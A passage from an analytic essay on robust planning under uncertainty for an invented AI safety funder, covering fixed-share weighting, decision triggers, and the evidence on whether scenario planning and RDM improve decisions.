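A single extreme reading can also mislead planners. In the winter of 2013–14 the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, about as often as its operators think it can reliably close in a year. But 41 of those closures were to limit flooding from a river swollen by weeks of heavy rain, and the barrier closed only a few times in each of the next few years. That winter's total alone didn't show that the barrier was nearly obsolete. The Environment Agency was right to follow several indicators over many years.

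#### Keeping a minimum share

Gradual changes can also go too far by compounding. Suppose the board starts with equal weights on urgent work and foundations, then halves the relative weight of foundations after each year in which events count against them. After ten such years, the ratio of foundations to urgent work is 1 to 1,024. If events then favor foundations and the ratio doubles every year, foundations need ten years to regain equal weight and an eleventh to outweigh urgent work.

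If the board never lets either weight fall below 5%, the ratio after ten bad years is 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1,024. Each good year then doubles the ratio, so foundations take the lead after the fifth, at 32 to 19.

Computer scientists have studied this problem as one of following the advice of several experts when the best expert may change. In *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced the *fixed-share* rule. The forecaster first adjusts each expert's weight according to the latest results, which gives weights $v_i$ that add up to 1. Each of the $N$ experts then gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, which the others divide equally:

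$$w_i = (1-\alpha)v_i + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} v_j$$

No expert's weight can then shrink to almost nothing, so one that starts doing well can recover quickly. With two options and $\alpha$ at about 2.6%, ten bad years leave the losing option with about 5% of the weight, the same as under the foundation's floor. It takes the lead after four good years instead of five, because it keeps receiving weight from the leader while it recovers.

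Herbster and Warmuth also proved a limit on the forecaster's extra loss compared with someone who knew in hindsight when to switch experts. The limit depends mainly on the number of switches. The proof assumes nothing about what causes the changes, which is attractive under deep uncertainty, but it does require regular feedback on how well every expert did. The foundation gets little of that feedback because it can't observe each year whether a theory programme is lowering the danger.

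A minimum share makes sense only if the best option can change. If the arrival date is fixed and every year brings good, independent evidence about it, the board should need eleven good years to outweigh ten bad ones. But yearly news about AI is rarely independent. Forecasters read the same reports, and Kokotajlo's forecast dates moved later and then earlier within about a year. Halving a weight after each report could count the same evidence several times.

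In the two-future example, keeping 5% in the losing option gives up 0.45 points if the early future is coming and 0.5 if the late one is. That seems a reasonable trade for a quicker recovery. The example may even understate the benefit, because a theory group that has closed can't reopen in a year, whatever weight the board gives it. The share has to be large enough to keep such a group open, so a small foundation would need a higher minimum or have to rely on another funder.

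### A template

A usable trigger needs six entries: the signpost, the source of the data, the threshold, the action, an owner who is responsible for carrying it out, and a review date. The invented foundation's list might look like this:

| Signpost | Source | Threshold | Action | Owner | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks that AI completes at a leading company | Company figures, checked by outside evaluators | Above 50% at any one company | Make no new grants longer than two years; board reviews the split within a month | Research director | 31 March 2027 |
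| Access for outside testers | Quarterly reports from the testers | Two of the three leading companies refuse it | Move new testing grants to open-weight models | Grants manager | 30 June 2027 |
| Computing power in the largest training runs | Epoch AI | Less than doubles in 18 months | Board considers more money for foundations | Research director | 31 December 2027 |
| Probability of the early future, averaged over the board | Secret ballot | Above 63% or below 42% | Shift money towards urgent work or foundations, keeping at least 5% in each | Chair | Every January and July |

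The thresholds, like the foundation, are invented, except for the 50%, which comes from Sarma and colleagues. Before adopting such a list, the board could test it on the past two years. A threshold that events would have crossed four times is probably too sensitive, and one they would never have crossed, even in a year when most forecasters changed their minds, may be too high to give any warning. The board should also name a second source for each signpost, because a company may stop publishing its figures and a test may run out of difficult questions.

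Publishing the list would let applicants plan around it and let outsiders check whether the foundation acts on it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a useful model for the record-keeping. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for such flaws. The page lists the goal's original wording, the target date of 1 January 2027, the completion date of 6 October and the date Anthropic removed the goal from its roadmap. The foundation would also have to record the action and whether anyone took it.

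Reviews are the easiest part to skip when everyone is busy, and people are likely to be busiest when AI is moving fastest. The foundation could therefore treat a missed review as a trigger and make no new grants longer than two years until the review takes place.

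## Evidence on whether robust planning improves decisions

The hypothetical foundation now has a plan, a stress test and a list of triggers, which took staff time that could have gone into finding better grants. Researchers have some evidence on whether these methods help people understand their problem, better evidence on whether they change people's choices, and almost none on whether they improve results.

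### Do people understand the problem better?

*Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert 2008) reports a survey that RAND conducted while reassessing the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's water plan. The respondents were managers, technical staff, local politicians and residents who attended RAND's workshops. The first three workshops compared probabilistic forecasts, ordinary written scenarios, and RDM combined with scenario discovery, the search for the conditions that make a plan fail.

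| Statement | Ordinary scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The last row matters because a plan usually needs the approval of people who did not attend the workshop.

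After a fourth workshop, 35% of participants said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious than before, 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75% thought its planners were better able to manage those outcomes. Participants were comparing their opinions with the ones they remembered having, and RAND had no comparison group that saw an ordinary presentation. In *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*, Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) describe their record of the earlier workshops as a basis for refining the approach, which is different from testing whether it works.

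The 40% is also hard to interpret, because a stress test doesn't show how likely the bad futures are. Some participants may have learned that the plan was more fragile than they had thought, which is a good reason to expect worse outcomes. Others may simply have found the failures vivid. *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) summarises a webinar in which the RAND behavioural scientist Andrew Parker warned that an easily imagined scenario may seem more probable than it is.

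Experiments have given mixed results on another claim by advocates, that scenarios reduce overconfidence. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found two earlier tests, both on students. Business students in one test became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology undergraduates in the other became more sure. Phadnis and colleagues then tested working professionals, whose average confidence hardly changed, going from 81.1% to 81.4% in one workshop.

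The wording of the instructions can matter more than the format. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment in which people assigned extreme values to the forces behind a set of scenarios. Those asked for "plausible" values chose about the same ones as those asked for "probable" values. Only the word "surprising" produced more extreme answers. A team that asks its staff for plausible futures may therefore get little more than their forecasts.

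### Do they choose differently?

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) describes the most direct test, an experiment in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with both economic and environmental goals. The researchers randomly assigned each person a computer dashboard that displayed either scenarios or forecasts. According to Maven's Notebook's summary of a webinar by Parker, one of the researchers, the team had picked out 18 strategies with relatively high expected value and designed five of them to be robust.

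Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way and were equally good at finding ones with a high expected value. But the people with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. The people with forecasts were more likely to agree that they had pictured one future and planned for it.

Earlier work had suggested a somewhat different effect. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Columbia Climate School's description of the project, states the hypothesis that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. The two groups explored similarly, which offers little support for that hypothesis.

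It is also debatable whether the scenario group chose better. Only the forecast dashboard showed probabilities. Both groups did equally well on expected value, so someone who trusted those probabilities and cared only about expected value would have no reason to prefer the scenario group's choices. The robust strategies would appeal more to someone who distrusted the probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scenarios make people choose more robustly, but it doesn't establish whether choosing that way is better.

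Phadnis and colleagues studied real decisions in three workshops at American transport agencies. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and they knew the agencies would use their advice. Each expert judged a list of investments over a 30-year horizon before seeing any scenario, after working through one, and after hearing how the investments fared in all of them. By the end, the experts had changed their recommendation or their confidence in it for 55% of their judgments in the first workshop and 69% in the second.

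In the third workshop, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside. The least flexible strategy's share of recommendations fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%.

These workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some experts would probably have changed their answers even without a workshop. That wouldn't easily explain a shift towards flexibility, but the questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the desired answer. The 351 pairs of recommendations also came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than the statistical tests imply.

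A single scenario can lead people to favour the investments that would be useful in it. In the second workshop, when a group voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgments about that investment became more favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. Some of this may be agreement with colleagues, since the groups discussed each scenario before voting. But an AI safety team that reads only *AI 2027* would probably come to favour grants that would be useful in that scenario. The people who most need to change their minds may also be the least likely to do so. In the first workshop, after one scenario, experts changed about 70% of the judgments they were less sure of, but only 36% of those they held with the highest confidence.

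Much of this research comes from people who developed the methods. Lempert, who helped create RDM, is an author of the fishery experiment and the water surveys. He also worked on the behavioural experiments on scenario discovery in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) and on a review of studies that evaluate scenario exercises, *Looking back on looking forward* (Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues). The poor score for ease of explanation suggests that RAND didn't hide unfavourable results. But a replication by people with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence than another study by the same group.

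### Do the results improve?

The usual example of success is Royal Dutch Shell, which adopted scenario planning before the 1973 oil crisis. *Scenario planning*, a review on the forum LessWrong, repeats the claim that this helped Shell cope better than its competitors. But one company's success is weak evidence, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios. A 2001 study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong firms may be more likely to use it.

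RDM's best-known result has a similar problem. The Southern California water agency's high-cost futures fell from about 120 to 25, but only in a computer model. The real plan runs until 2030, and nobody can rerun those 25 years under the old plan to compare the two. RAND's accounts also differ on what the agency decided. In 2008, Lempert credited the analysis with more early investment in water efficiency, whereas in 2013 RAND credited it with extra recycling and storage. The agency may have done both.

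A proper test of results would have to be very large. Suppose that ordinary plans succeed 50% of the time and robust planning raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

plans in each group, and they might have to follow each plan for decades. It would also be hard to find enough organisations willing to let a coin toss decide how they plan.

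Even a good robust plan will often look like a mistake afterwards. For example, a robust plan might score 1 point lower than the ordinary plan in a future with a 90% probability, and 20 points higher in one with a 10% probability. It is better by 1.1 points on average, but there is a 90% chance that an observer will see only the 1-point loss.

Published accounts make robust planning look more successful than it is. Consultants have good reason to write up projects that pleased their clients, but an agency that drops a method after six months has little reason to report it.

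Figures on use don't measure how well a method works either. By 1981, 38% of *Fortune* 1000 companies reported using scenario planning. RAND wrote in 2013 that many water agencies had begun to integrate RDM into their planning, but gave no count. An agency can run the analysis and still approve the plan it already had. Judging by the surveys, one reason may be that staff find the results useful but can't explain them to the people who decide. The cost of building a model is another obstacle, especially for a small funder.

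No AI safety organisation appears to have published an evaluation of whether its own scenario or portfolio planning improved its decisions. The AI Futures Project says that writing a story about a pause changed its views on policy, which is useful evidence but self-reported. It has published grades for its forecasts, but not for any decisions people made using them.

### How AI forecasts have done

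Forecasters do at least have to compare their predictions with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI progress had reached about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but that figure combined very different measures. The scenario's most important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17%. They explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. For example, a forecaster might expect the speed-up to rise from 1.10 to 1.20 in a year, and later decide that it rose from 1.02 to 1.12. The increase is as large as predicted, but measured from the original 1.10 it appears to be only a fifth of that.

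Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the forecasters graded one of their own guesses against another. A low grade may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the present rather than a poor forecast of the trend. Company revenue is much easier to check, and Kokotajlo noted later in the year that it had passed the scenario's forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute provides a cleaner test, because it collected forecasts in a 2022 tournament, before the outcomes were known. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts on the subject gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions on AI performance, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Todd's later scoring found the same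 bias towards expecting slow progress. Four questions on related subjects are a small sample, but the errors all point the same way, so averaging would not cancel them out.

### Would better probabilities help more?

Someone could accept all this and still think that planners should spend their money on forecasting instead of robustness. The foundation's invented payoffs show why. When only the early and late futures were possible, and equally likely, its best immediate choice had an expected value of 6.5. If it could buy a forecast that was right with probability $q$ in either future, and followed it by funding urgent work or foundations, it would expect

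$$0.5\,[10q + (1-q)] + 0.5\,[12q + 2(1-q)] = 1.5 + 9.5q$$

A forecast that was right 80% of the time would raise the expected value to 9.1, while splitting the budget equally would give 6.25. If the forecast were free, it would be worth following as long as it was right more than 53% of the time.

The board doesn't know $q$. If the forecast were right only 40% of the time, following it would give 5.3, and the board would do better to ignore it. The board can't estimate $q$ from the tournament either, because the tournament's resolved questions were about much nearer events.

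Choosing the model with the best forecasts can lead to worse management, according to *The Forecast Trap* (2021), a study of managing natural resources. This can happen when none of the available models is correct and more than one model could lead to the right action. For example, one model might predict next year's fish stock badly but still recommend the right catch, while a model that predicts the stock better recommends catching too many.

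People may not use a good forecast. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports an experiment with policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, who received a summary of the forecasts for global warming by 2100. They gave it less weight than their own prior beliefs. The summary had more influence when it showed the individual models' estimates as well as the range. This suggests that a better forecast may not change minds by itself, and that its presentation matters.

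Schindler (2015) argues that researchers probably can't understand ecosystems well enough to remove the deep uncertainty, so they should help policymakers find strategies that work across many plausible futures. Lempert takes a similar view of climate policy, writing in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that robust decision making (RDM) is meant to produce better decisions rather than better predictions. That is a fair description of the aim, but evidence that RDM achieves it would have to come from the results of decisions, and there is hardly any such evidence.

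Forecasting is worth funding when a question will resolve soon and forecasters have a record on similar ones, as with next year's computing costs. They have no such record for a ten-year theory programme, so a robust plan is a reasonable substitute there. Forecasting can also support robust planning. For example, if a stress test shows that the choice depends on whether the early future is more than 36% likely, forecasters can focus on that question.

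### How to check a plan that claims to be robust

Since outsiders can rarely wait for the results, they have to judge the planning itself. These checks need no model, only answers from the planners:

1. What did they compare the plan with? Robustness is relative, so they should be able to show how the most obvious alternative did in the same futures.
2. Where does the plan fail? If it passes in every future, the futures were probably too easy. It is worth asking how many failures the explanation covers. The water agency's three conditions accounted for 70% of its high-cost futures, according to Lempert, which leaves about 36 of the 120 unexplained. RAND's later summary gives the more comforting message that the plan should do reasonably well if the three don't occur together.
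3. Who wrote the futures, and did anyone ask for surprising ones? At least one should embarrass the organisation.
4. Did the planners define failure before they saw the results? If a slightly different definition, or one extra option, would change the choice, they should admit it.
5. What does the protection cost if the expected future arrives? The foundation's split between urgent work and foundations pays about 5.3 in the early future, where urgent work alone would have paid 10. A planner who can't name any cost has probably not looked for one.
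6. What did the exercise change? The best evidence is a dated note of what the organisation would have done without it. The invented foundation has no such note, because its board never wrote down how it would have spent the money before the staff started listing futures.
7. Which probabilities does the plan still depend on? "None" is almost never true, since somebody chose which futures to include.
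8. Has the organisation ever changed course because of one of its own triggers? A new organisation can't have done so yet, but one with five years of reviews and no changes should be able to explain why.
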